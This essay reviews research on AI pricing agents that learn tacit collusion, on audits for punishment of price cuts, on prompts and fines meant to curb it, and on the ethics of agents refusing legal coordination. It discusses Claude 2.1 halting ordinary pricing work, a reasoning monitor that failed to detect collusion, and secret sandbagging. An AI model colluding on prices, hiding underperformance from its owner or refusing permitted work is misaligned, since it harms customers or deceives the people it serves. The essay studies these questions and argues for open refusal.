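- After a 10% cut, the rival follows by more than a firm maximising its current profit would.
- The cut leaves the firm that made it worse off over nine periods.

They also multiply all prices and costs by ten. A strategy based on profits should scale up with them, while a fixed habit such as "charge 50 cents over cost" will not. They then train agents that give no weight to future periods and so have no reason to punish price cuts. Finally, they test agents known to punish. A language model instructed to answer price cuts with the competitive price did so, and the audit detected the punishment.

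### What small language models learned

Tran and Yu used the audit on small language models they had trained to set prices in the test market. The main one, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters. In each period it received recent prices and profits and output a new price. Before training, it typically charged about $8.60, did not respond to its rival and earned 13% of the competitive profit.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same market eight times in parallel for 16 periods. It makes the model more likely to choose a price if that price led to more profit than the average of the eight runs, with later profits discounted by 10% per period. The model learns nothing from the comparison if all eight runs go the same way, and GRPO cannot reward a strategy that the model never tries.

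They trained the model against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself:

| Trained against | Price when paired with a copy | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Effect on the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | $1.50 | None | Loses about 2 |
| A rival that copies its last price | $2.00 | None | Gains about 9 |
| A rival that cheats (first of nine runs) | $2.00 | Matches it in full | Loses about 4 |

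The last column adds up the change in profit over nine periods, again on the scale where the competitive profit is 22.30 per period.

The agent that trained against its own copies learned to add a fixed 50 cents to its cost, which put its price close to the competitive level in the market where it trained. When Tran and Yu multiplied costs and prices by ten, it still added 50 cents, although the competitive margin was now $4.73.

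The copying rival plays tit-for-tat, charging whatever the agent charged last period. A price cut wins the agent customers for one period before the rival matches it, so the agent learned to keep its price high. But this rival never cuts first, so the agent never had to respond to a price cut. When it is paired with a copy of itself, it ignores the copy's price cuts. Each firm could earn more by undercutting the other, but neither does. Tran and Yu describe these agents as deterred, because they learned to avoid punishment without learning to punish. This happened in all three training runs.

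The cheating rival charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, undercuts it by 10–25% about half the time. It stops undercutting for ten periods only if the agent starts a price war, charging at least 10 cents less than both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price. The agent learned to copy the rival's last price and never learned to start a price war. Copying earns a quick profit because the rival often goes back to the monopoly price, leaving the agent with the lower price.

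When this agent plays against a copy of itself, each firm punishes a 10% price cut by matching it. Both firms charge $2.00 and earn about 33 per period, the same as the pair that trained against tit-for-tat. That pair ignores a 10% cut, so we can't tell from these prices and profits whether a pair punishes price cuts.

The punishment for a price cut is weak. A firm that cuts from $2.00 to $1.80 earns about 42.1 that period instead of 33.3. Its rival then copies the $1.80 while the first firm copies the rival's old $2.00, so the first firm earns only 23.7. It has gained 8.8 and lost 9.7, and then the firms swap places again. Because the gain and loss are so close, small differences in how long they keep alternating determine whether the cut is profitable. Cuts of 5% or less were profitable in the first run even though the rival matched them, because $2.00 is above the monopoly price and both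 firms earn more slightly below it. Cuts of 20% lost money.

This helps explain why only four of the nine training runs produced pairs that enforce their price, two of them narrowly. In three other runs, the copies also charged about $2.00 and matched cuts, but a 10% cut was still profitable. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share that enforces is 14–79%. Among other models that Tran and Yu trained against the cheater, three of nine pairs enforced high prices. A different training method, proximal policy optimisation, produced enforcement in all three runs, although one of them failed when repeated.

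Tran and Yu also put an agent trained against the cheater in the same market as one trained against tit-for-tat. Both charged $2.00. The audit correctly showed that only the cheater-trained agent punished price cuts, so a high price can depend on one firm punishing cuts while the other charges the high price without doing so.

The price war would have earned about 5% more than copying. The language model didn't learn to wage price wars because it tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters were no more likely to try one. Q-learning agents, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into one in ten of the language model's responses and rewarded them as if the model had chosen them, it learned to wage them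 in all four runs. In three of those runs, however, it did so only in situations like those where they had been inserted.

A developer could accidentally create an agent that punishes discounts. Training a pricing agent to cope with rivals that discount heavily is a sensible commercial goal, but in some of these runs it had this effect. Whether customers then pay more depends on what the competitor uses. Prices can stay high if the competitor uses a copy of the same agent or one that trained against tit-for-tat.

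These experiments are narrower than the conclusion. They use small models in a market with two firms, and the main test covers only price cuts that last one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only persistent undercutting. Some of the high prices also disappeared when Tran and Yu multiplied the prices by ten. More capable models may find strategies that these did not, and GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, matched price cuts.

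### What an agent would have to notice

None of these agents made a deal or used private data, so an agent that refused only those two things could have behaved exactly as they did. It would also have to refuse to keep prices high through rewards and punishments, but it is hard to say which actions that rules out. The cheater-trained agent matches lower prices, which customers usually welcome. The agent trained against tit-for-tat charges too much but punishes nobody.

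Past prices would not help much, since both pairs charged $2.00 in nearly every period. It would not help to look for an intention to collude either, because the training never aimed at collusion.

A more workable check is to calculate which price would earn an agent the most this period if its rival's price stayed the same. In the test market, that price is about $1.69 when the rival charges $2.00. An agent that also charges $2.00 is therefore giving up profit this period, and it can detect this without identifying whether it does so to avoid punishment, out of habit or by mistake. If both firms keep resetting their prices this way, prices fall to the competitive level of $1.473.

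Tran and Yu's comparison agents, which were trained to maximize only current profit, come close to this policy. These versions of Qwen3-0.6B ended within about three cents of the competitive price when paired with themselves, whichever of the three rivals they had trained against. But ignoring future profits is too crude for a landlord, whose leases last for months and who has good reason to consider future vacancies. A conscientious pricing agent should count future profits from its own tenants but disregard those that come from rivals keeping their rents high. An agent that learns only from total profit has no easy way to separate the two.

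The check also requires the agent to know demand. Two firms that always charge $2.00 never learn how many customers they would get at $1.69, so the agent has to try lower prices from time to time and keep trying them after a bad result. The Q-learning traders that gave no weight to future profits still placed orders that were too small, because a few unlucky losses had led them to avoid larger ones. An agent with the same fault could wrongly estimate that its high price was the most profitable.

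Including a reference price in the prompt can change the prices agents set. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", most of the trained Qwen3-0.6B agents opened at exactly $1.34, and twelve of the nineteen kept that price in at least 90% of periods. One agent given $1.70 instead stayed close to that price. A supplier that gave competing firms the same reference price might therefore align their prices, even if it used no private data and no agent punished price cuts. To refuse to coordinate in this way, each agent would have to work out its own best price and ignore the reference price.

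## What language-model pricing agents do when told not to collude

A landlord who does not want to collude can say so in a language-model agent's prompt, the text the model receives before it sets a price. A Q-learning agent cannot be instructed this way because it has only a table of estimated profits, so its owner can change its behaviour only by changing how it learns.

Language models also start with knowledge of markets, because their training text includes textbook accounts of how a few large sellers compete (Keppo, Li and colleagues, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2025). A model can therefore set sensible prices almost at once, whereas Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of periods. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted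 generative-AI pricing tools.

A model that has read about antitrust law may recognise a price-fixing proposal, but it has also read how cartels work, which could help it collude. Fish and colleagues think published antitrust cases could make later models more likely to collude.

### How ordinary instructions led to high prices

Fish and colleagues ran two language-model agents in the test market for 300 periods. In each period, the prompt gave the agent its goal, its cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. Because the model keeps no memory between periods, the prompt also included the plans and insights the model had written the period before. The prompt did not include the demand formula or mention collusion.

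Of five models first tested, each as the only seller in the market, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price. The main experiment therefore used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and ran in December 2023 and January 2024.

Two prompts, P1 and P2, made long-run profit the top priority but had different endings. P1 told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

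Over the last 50 periods, pairs of P2 agents charged $1.69 on average and had a profit gain of about 0.55. Pairs of P1 agents charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. The P2 prompt states that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, but the P1 agents also had this information. When Fish and colleagues asked them 20 times whether it was true, every answer was yes.

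A firm could therefore end up charging near-monopoly prices because of a sentence that no lawyer would object to. But the effect depends on the rival. A P1 agent charged less against a P2 agent than against another P1 agent, and the P2 agent charged even less and earned more than the P1 agent.

The agents' written plans may help explain why prices stayed high. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and let it choose a price again. It charged about 4 cents more. Plans to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. So the written plans influence prices, but 4 cents is small next to the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and replacing the plan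 also erased the agent's other notes.

It is less clear that these agents punished price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated that when a rival's price fell by one cent, a P1 agent lowered its next price by 0.10 cents and a P2 agent by 0.02 cents. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But a firm maximising only its current profit would lower its price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 cents, so the responses are weaker than ordinary competition would produce. The estimate comes from everyday price movements and could miss a stronger response to a large cut. In Tran and Yu's tests, for example, GPT-5.2 matched the deliberate cuts.

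Telling an agent to care less about the future should lower prices if concern about the future is keeping them high. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding a statement to P2 that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed, at $1.685 compared with $1.689, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. One possible explanation is that any mention of the future made the model focus on it.

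Newer models have not removed the problem, though the size of the effect depends on the model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran P1 on GPT-5.2, then two months old, and found an average price of $1.79 and a profit gain of about 0.43. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, and again found higher prices under P1. This time only about 5% of the P1 runs exceeded the monopoly price, and the P2 agents charged less than the competitive price on average.

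### Adding "avoid collusion" to the prompt

None of those prompts told the agents to refuse anything. Riemer and colleagues added such an instruction in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model from January 2025 that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. They ran each prompt 20 times, with 300 periods per run, and started both agents within 5 cents of the competitive price.

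The plain prompt instructed the agent to seek the highest long-run profit. The next version added an instruction to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". Two longer versions also included a warning of catastrophic fines or Wikipedia's account of how cartels work. For comparison, another prompt explicitly instructed the agents to collude.

| Prompt | Average price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
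|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 43.5 | 27.4 | 0.442 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.782 | 41.5 | 29.5 | 0.611 |
| Maximise profit, avoid collusion | $1.900 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a warning about fines | $1.957 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 0.211 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's account of cartels | $2.068 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 0.013 |

The agents told to avoid collusion charged more on average than the agents told to collude. In the Wikipedia version, only about 58 of every 100 customers bought anything, compared with 94 under competition. Judged by profit alone, the instruction would have seemed to work, and the Wikipedia version would have looked almost perfectly competitive.

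The firms lost too, even though a steady price of $1.90 is close to the monopoly price and would have earned each firm about 33.7 per period. The agents' prices must therefore have varied widely over time, between runs or between firms. Suppose both firms charged $1.50 in half the periods and $2.30 in the other half. The average price would be $1.90, but each firm would sell only about 33 units and earn about 24 per period, close to what Riemer and colleagues measured. The firms would earn less on each unit at $1.50, and most customers would buy nothing at $2.30.

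Dividing the table's profit figures by units sold gives an average margin of 63 cents under the plain prompt and 70 cents under the instruction to avoid collusion. So under that instruction, buyers paid about 7 cents more, and 17 fewer of every hundred potential customers bought anything. The firms' margin was 11 or 12% higher, but they sold 20% less, so their profit was lower.

With only 20 runs per prompt, chance could easily explain the fall in profit, but the rise in price is slightly too large for that. The safest conclusion is that the instruction failed to lower prices. It is less certain that the instruction reduced the firms' profits.

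The failure may also have little to do with collusion, because this model followed other economic instructions badly. When Riemer and colleagues told the two agents to sell as much as possible, the agents sold less than those told to maximise profit. As the only seller in a market, the model earned 72% of the possible profit when told to maximise profit and 88% when told to maximise sales. An agent that cannot reliably find the most profitable price when it is the only seller is unlikely to find the competitive price when it has a rival.

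GPT-5.4, a much more capable model that OpenAI released in 2026, gave a very different result. With the plain profit prompt, it charged $1.554 and had a profit gain of 0.202. When the prompt told it to avoid collusion, its price fell to $1.474 and its profit gain to zero. The competitive price is $1.473, so here the low profit gain does reflect competition. Adding the warning about fines and the Wikipedia text made no further difference. Keppo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

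### Monitoring notices and fines

Riemer and colleagues told the DeepSeek agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both. The average price was $1.669 without a notice, $1.619 with the notice about behaviour, $1.716 with the notice about thoughts and $1.566 with the notice about both. The profit gain fell from 0.439 to 0.278 when the notice mentioned behaviour, alone or with thoughts, and did not change when it mentioned only thoughts. Results varied enough between runs that none of these changes in profit is clearly distinguishable from chance.

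One notice, which said that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts, may even have backfired. When it was added to a prompt that hinted at the benefits of cooperating with competitors, the agents' profit gain rose from 0.323 to 0.621. A second language model that read the agents' reasoning rated them no more likely to be colluding than before, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the change. Riemer and colleagues had more success by altering the model's internal activity directly, which brought prices close to the competitive level.

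Fines did not work reliably either. Riemer and colleagues had the same DeepSeek model act as a "Warden" that fined the firms after seeing their prices and profits. The profit gain fell only from 0.442 to 0.393 with two firms, and it rose from 0.154 to 0.308 with three.

The small size of the fines probably explains much of this. The prompt told the Warden to keep prices low but also to fine the firms as little as possible. In the two-firm market, the Warden took about 4% of the firms' profit, roughly a quarter of what they earned above the competitive level, so they still earned more than they would have under competition.

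Larger and more predictable penalties seem to lower prices more. When Garra reduced the agents' profits by the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging, prices under P1 fell close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt also lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Adding a third seller, which Garra calls an active random entrant, had the strongest effect. These results are preliminary and come from a single model, but they suggest that an agent instructed to pursue profit responds more to a change in profit than to a warning.

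### When the rival is a different kind of agent

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, which may make coordination easier than it is among real firms. Keppo and colleagues tested agents against different rivals. Their main model was related to Riemer and colleagues' agent but larger, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. They ran each pairing 10 times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

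Each agent's prompt included a discount factor that set how patient the agent was. The factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic agents, for whom only the current period's profit counted. The last column shows the average price on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%).

| Pairing | Average price | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.801 | 73% |
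| Two patient agents, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.775 | 67% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.619 | 32% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.576 | 23% |
| Two myopic agents | $1.472 | 0% |

Pairing models of different ability barely reduced prices. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two equal models. So a landlord cannot count on competition just because the building next door uses a cheaper model.

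Differences in patience and information mattered more. Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of information with a version of the grim trigger calculation in which the rival may not notice a price cut. A firm gains more by holding its price if its discount factor is at least

$$\frac{g}{g+\rho L}$$

Here *g* is the one-period gain from cutting the price, *L* is the profit lost in each period after the rival retaliates, and ρ is the chance that the rival notices the cut. In the test market, *g* is about 7.4 and *L* about 11.5. If the rival always notices, the threshold is 0.39. If it notices one cut in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.87, so only a much more patient firm would hold its price.

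This matters for refusal because hiding a rival's past prices from just one agent brought prices most of the way down. Withholding those prices is also easier to verify than an instruction to avoid collusion. But the experiment withheld posted prices, which anyone in a real market could look up, so the result is only weak evidence about the private leases in the RealPage case.

Keppo and colleagues also found that coordination weakened with more sellers, but their figures overstate this effect. Three patient agents settled at $2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. With five, the lowest price averaged $1.51, which the paper reports as 3% above the competitive level, using the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. With five sellers and the same demand settings, the competitive price is about $1.31, so the lowest price was still about 15% above the competitive level.

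Language-model agents also failed to settle on a high price with Q-learning rivals. When the Q-learning agent kept learning, the lower of the two prices averaged $1.58. Keppo and colleagues think Q-learning agents cannot interpret the language model's attempts to coordinate. The length of the runs may also matter, since 1,000 periods is a very short time for Q-learning.

### How the firm sets up the agent

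The same kind of agent can also price differently depending on what information it gets and how often it decides. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. The competitive price is close to cost, and most ordinary learning algorithms end up near it.

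Language-model agents that read the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices well above cost. Other agents read a summary of their own past profits and, once every 25 periods, assigned a probability to each possible price. When two of these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. A firm might choose the second design just to pay for fewer model calls, and unintentionally make its market more competitive.

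Pairing agents of different designs can bring high prices back. In one pairing, one agent saw its rival's prices and the other did not. The first set a high price, and the second learned to undercut it by a profitable amount. The first sometimes lowered its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", and it can keep both firms' prices above cost.

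An agent that refuses to coordinate can still charge high prices. If its rival charges the highest price customers will pay, the agent profits most by charging just below that. It has made no deal and punished nobody, and it is undercutting its rival as a competitive firm should, but customers still pay almost the highest price until the rival cuts its own. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm sets up its agent, as well as the model and the prompt.

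### Knowing what refusal requires

The instruction to avoid tacit collusion does not specify a price. An agent could read it as a rule against matching its rival's price, and so price above or below it. It could also read the instruction as a ban on secret messages, which these agents cannot send anyway. To price competitively, an agent has to work out from past sales which price would earn the most if its rival's price did not depend on its own. The small DeepSeek model was given the aim but not the method, and it probably lacked the skill to find one.

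What an agent says about collusion is also a poor guide to how it will price. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude. It said it would not, although an earlier version of GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiments. By contrast, Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, stopped setting prices in two of its three trial runs, even though it was the only seller in the market and had nobody to collude with. One of its explanations was that its advice could "take advantage of consumers".

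Keppo and colleagues' myopic agents, by contrast, priced competitively without any instruction about collusion. Their prompt gave them a discount factor of zero, which specified exactly which profits to count. Fish and colleagues' vaguer statement that early profit is preferable did not make GPT-4 price competitively. Because the two experiments used different models, the comparison only suggests that telling an agent what to maximise works better than telling it what to avoid. A discount factor of zero would still be too crude for a landlord.

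GPT-5.4 may be able to work out the method for itself. It reached the competitive price after being told only to avoid collusion, and without that instruction its prices were 8 cents higher. However, both agents had the same instruction and started within 5 cents of the competitive price, so they may have succeeded mainly by keeping their prices near where they started. A harder test would start them at $1.925, or change the cost halfway through. If the cost per unit rose from $1 to $1.20, the competitive price would rise to about $1.65. An agent that understood the instruction would raise its price to match, even though $1.65 had been well above the competitive price before the change.

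## Whether an agent should refuse coordination that is legal

GPT-5.4 priced competitively once prompted to avoid collusion, so developers may soon be able to build pricing agents that reliably refuse to coordinate. Deciding whether an agent should refuse is harder when the coordination is legal.

Suppose a firm in the test market uses an agent that relies only on public prices and sends no messages. The agent detects that its rival matches it at the monopoly price of $1.925 and also matches any cut, so it stays at $1.925. The firm has broken no law, because nobody agreed to anything, and it earns 33.75 per period instead of 22.30.

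Its customers are worse off. Their total benefit is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. With logit demand, if both firms charge *p*, this comes to

$$25 \ln\left(2e^{(2-p)/0.25} + 1\right)$$

dollars per period, or about $71.50 at the competitive price and $32.70 at the monopoly price. Customers therefore lose about $39, while the two firms together gain only about $23. Nobody gets the other $16, which is the value of the sales that no longer happen.

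### The case for refusing

The philosopher Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics, which he calls the market failures approach in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), bears directly on this case. It starts from the fact that business is adversarial, because a firm tries to take customers from its rivals and charges what it can. Heath justifies this by its effect on everyone else. Firms that compete for customers have to keep their prices down and make things people want. In the ideal case, the result is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off.

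Some ways of earning a profit weaken the competition that justifies profit-seeking. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath objects to exploiting market imperfections, not to seeking profit. A factory does this when it dumps its waste in a river and makes other people bear part of its costs. Two firms do it when they stop competing on price and hold their prices at $1.925. The outcome is also inefficient, because customers could pay the firms $23 to return to the competitive price and still be $16 better off.

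The same review compares a healthy market to a good football game, where the players have to be adversaries. If a draw would send both teams through, they can pass the ball around for ninety minutes without breaking a rule or exchanging a word, but they are no longer playing the game that people came to see. Similarly, agents that match each other's high prices can stay within the law without really competing.

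Brennan, in *Book Reviews*, calls Heath's theory "perhaps the only good general theory of business ethics", but two of its critics' objections matter here.

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that Heath takes his standard from perfect competition, which real markets never achieve. When a market has several imperfections, removing one can make things worse. If two petrol stations keep their prices high, for example, people drive less and pollute less. An agent that restored competition would help drivers but might harm everyone else. But this is a reason to look at the particular market, since it is hard to think of a similar benefit when landlords keep rents high.

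Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath's approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough in real markets. The test market shows how it could be too demanding. Under perfect competition, prices fall to cost, so an agent that took the ideal literally would charge $1 and make no profit. But the competitive price in the test market includes a margin of 47 cents, because the two products differ and some customers prefer each one. A more workable rule would let the firm profit from those differences, but not from its rival's fear of retaliation.

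Endörfer and Larue also point out that people can still suffer serious harms in perfectly competitive markets. A family may be unable to afford even a competitive rent, and an agent's refusal to coordinate does not change that.

### A firm that follows a price leader

The rule is harder to apply to a firm that only follows other firms' prices. Riemer and colleagues mention the classic example of a petrol station that silently matches the prices of the station across the street. The follower never raises its price first and never threatens anyone, so it is unclear whether it is doing anything wrong.

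Suppose both firms in the test market charge $1.473, and one firm, the leader, raises its price to $1.925. If the other firm doesn't raise its price, the leader's profit falls from 22.30 to about 11.80. So unless the leader has made a mistake, it must expect the other firm to follow.

The follower now has good reason to raise its own price, because customers have a worse alternative than before. Its most profitable response is about $1.66, which earns it about 41. By Heath's reasoning, this profit is acceptable even though customers pay more, because the follower would charge $1.66 whatever the leader's reason for raising its price, and it is still competing for the leader's customers.

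If the follower raises its price to $1.925, it earns 33.75, about 7 less than it could have earned this period. That makes sense only if it expects the leader to keep its price high in return, so the part of the increase above $1.66 lacks a justification. An agent can therefore follow a leader without coordinating, as long as it would charge the same price if the leader were never going to react.

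In real markets the two are often mixed. A leader may raise its rents because a large employer is moving to town, and a follower that knows less about the area may sensibly treat the increase as evidence that demand has risen. It should then raise its estimate of what tenants will pay and set its rent from that. It may well end up at the leader's rent, and an outsider could not easily tell why.

### The case against

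The landlord pays for the agent and bears the losses if it earns too little. Employees usually carry out lawful instructions even when they would have chosen differently, and arguably software should too. Heath would answer that the norms of competition and of the modern corporation already implicitly limit profit-seeking, so a manager's duty to the owners doesn't extend to profits that those norms rule out. This answer will persuade only people who accept his theory. Someone who thinks the duty comes from a promise will say that a supplier who promised the highest possible profit has to deliver it. That view gives suppliers a reason to promise less, and it doesn't require them to promise the highest possible profit.

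A rule against matching also seems to hold software to a stricter standard than people, since a human manager may lawfully watch a rival's price and match it. Riemer and colleagues reply that treating the two alike is a "category error", because software coordinates more easily. That supports changing the law, but it doesn't establish what an agent should do before the law changes. A simpler answer is that the moral argument applies to people too. A manager who keeps rents high by relying on her rivals to match them earns the same unjustified profit. Her conduct is legal partly because nobody can reliably distinguish it from competition.

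A more practical objection is that the agent cannot know the competitive price. In an experiment, the researchers write the demand formula, so they can calculate that price. Riemer and colleagues concede that nobody knows the demand formula outside the laboratory, so nobody can measure exactly how far profits exceed the competitive level.

However, the agent doesn't need the exact figure. If the rival charges $1.473 and the agent misses its own best price by five cents in either direction, its firm loses only about 1% of its profit. Customers also still pay much closer to the competitive price than to the monopoly price, which is 45 cents above the competitive one. Counting the right profits matters more, and the agent can do that with a rough estimate of demand.

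I would expect economists advising a regulator to object most strongly that agents should not make competition policy. Legislatures and courts normally decide which markets need lower prices, and they can hear evidence and correct their mistakes. One manager sets rents for a few buildings, but a supplier can install the same agent at thousands of firms. If its designers misjudge a market, the same mistake will affect prices at all of those firms.

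But no choice of agent is neutral. A supplier who installs a profit-maximising agent at thousands of firms also affects prices in all those markets. If those agents learn to match each other, customers pay more, and no legislature decided that either. The objection does set a sensible limit on refusal, which is that a conscientious pricing agent should control only its own prices. It shouldn't sell below its best price to break up a cartel, for example, since that would use the owner's money to police the market.

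### Refusing only what is illegal

An agent could avoid making its own competition policy by refusing only what the law forbids. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that are "loyal to their principals, but only within the bounds of the law", where principals are the people or organisations an agent works for. Under the proposal, the law would give agents duties about as broad as people's and require developers to design agents that fulfil them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the new idea here as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights.

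O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on high-stakes uses such as government. Software might carry out an unlawful order that an official might refuse, and legal immunity often protects the state afterwards. Earlier scholars imagined that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read laws with some reliability, and that future agents could keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

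A law-following agent would be useful for pricing software because the rules on rent-setting differ between states. It could turn down a rival's proposal to charge $1.90, and it could stop using certain data in New York that it is still allowed to use elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the law a more legitimate guide for agents than values chosen by a developer, which answers much of the worry about private competition policy.

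But their proposal would still allow tacit collusion. People have no legal duty to undercut a rival whose high price they could match, so an agent with similar duties wouldn't have to either. Both agents in the opening example could follow the law and stay at $1.925. Refusing illegal deals might not reduce their owners' profits, since matching already earns them the monopoly profit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

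*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a business that uses it much like a fairly trusted employer and to follow its reasonable instructions without demanding reasons, unless they involve a serious ethical violation such as "being asked to behave illegally". In a passage about illegitimate attempts to seize power, Anthropic compares Claude to an employee who "might refuse to violate antitrust law".

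Those passages cover explicit collusion. For legal conduct, Anthropic wants Claude to use judgement, taking care with help that is "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society" and weighing the harm against the benefits. Relevant factors include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and whether Claude causes it directly.

Most of these factors count against keeping the price at $1.925. The harm is nearly certain and affects every customer without their consent, and the agent causes it by setting the price. But the loss to each customer is small, and the owner has a legitimate interest in profit. Anthropic also wants Claude to lean strongly towards conventional behaviour, because Claude often lacks context and cannot check what it is told. If Claude has doubts, it should raise them or decline rather than take more drastic action.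 So the document supports refusal but does not clearly require it. It also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a company that builds specialised pricing software might use a different model.

OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model within both.

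In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the new version puts more emphasis than the old one on "violating applicable laws" when describing the purpose of the highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override. The principle of controlling side effects moved down to a level where a user can explicitly override it. If higher rents count as a side effect, a landlord could tell the agent to ignore them.

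High rents may not count as a side effect. The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. A high rent that earns the landlord more is not a mistake, because it is how the agent does what the landlord asked. Minimising harm would be a better reason to refuse, but it has to be weighed against faithfulness to what the landlord wants.

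Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic overstates its constitution's legitimacy, since a company wrote it and borrowed the language of public law. The same criticism would apply to a developer's rule against matching prices, so it is more important that the firms using the agent know about the rule.

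### Telling the owner

If an agent that won't keep prices high priced competitively and said nothing, customers would benefit and the owner would probably never find out. But an owner who had asked for the highest long-run profit would believe that a profit of 22.30 was the best the agent could do. Anthropic calls this sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is one's best, and rules it out for Claude. It wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" instead, who makes clear that it isn't helping but need not always explain why.

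Hiding the refusal from the agent's owner would be a bad idea even for someone who cares only about customers. An owner who sees low profits can't tell whether the agent is refusing to coordinate, has misjudged demand or is favouring a competitor. If owners learned that agents sometimes give up profit in secret, they would have reason to distrust all pricing agents, including those that price well.

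Open refusal avoids the deception, but the agent has to keep setting prices. If it stops, as Claude 2.1 did in two of its trial runs, the landlord has no rents to advertise and the tenants gain nothing. The agent should continue to price competitively and tell the landlord what it is leaving out, ideally before the landlord relies on it. Anthropic makes the same point about timing with the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

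The agent could also let the owner decide. It might report that raising the rent by $50 would be profitable only if the building next door kept matching the increase, and ask whether to go ahead. This respects the owner's authority and makes a person responsible for the choice. But if she says yes, the tenants pay the same rent as if the agent had coordinated without asking.

Disclosure may still discourage some owners because it leaves a record. Riemer and colleagues note that managers often have to justify their decisions in meetings, emails and text messages, which can later serve as evidence. An owner who would readily accept a high rent recommended by a program might hesitate to approve a written explanation of why it works.

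It seems most defensible for the supplier to state, when it sells the agent, that the agent will refuse to coordinate even where coordination is legal. The owner then knows what she is buying, the agent doesn't have to hide anything, and no one has promised her the profit from coordination.

### "Another agent would do it anyway"

An owner or developer might accept all this and still say that refusing is pointless because another agent would coordinate anyway. Anthropic does list counterfactual impact, the difference Claude's own action makes, among the factors that affect how much a harm should count. Its example is a request for freely available information.

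In a duopoly the excuse is false if the other agent is the rival's, because a high price needs both firms. If the refusing agent's price cuts bring both firms down to the competitive price, customers are $39 per period better off than at the monopoly price. Even if the rival stays at $1.925, customers gain about $13 per period because they can buy from the refusing firm for $1.66. The German petrol stations fit this pattern, as margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations used pricing software.

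It is also false if both firms use copies of the same agent. A copy that predicts the other will coordinate anyway is predicting its own behaviour. If the developer had trained the agent to refuse, both copies would refuse. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to think of its responses as policies, because many people may send it the same request.

The excuse is much stronger if the other agent would replace the one that refuses. A landlord who dislikes the refusal can cancel the contract and buy an agent that matches the rents next door, so the tenants benefit only until the new agent takes over. The excuse may also hold in a market with many sellers, where the others could tolerate one small firm that charges less.

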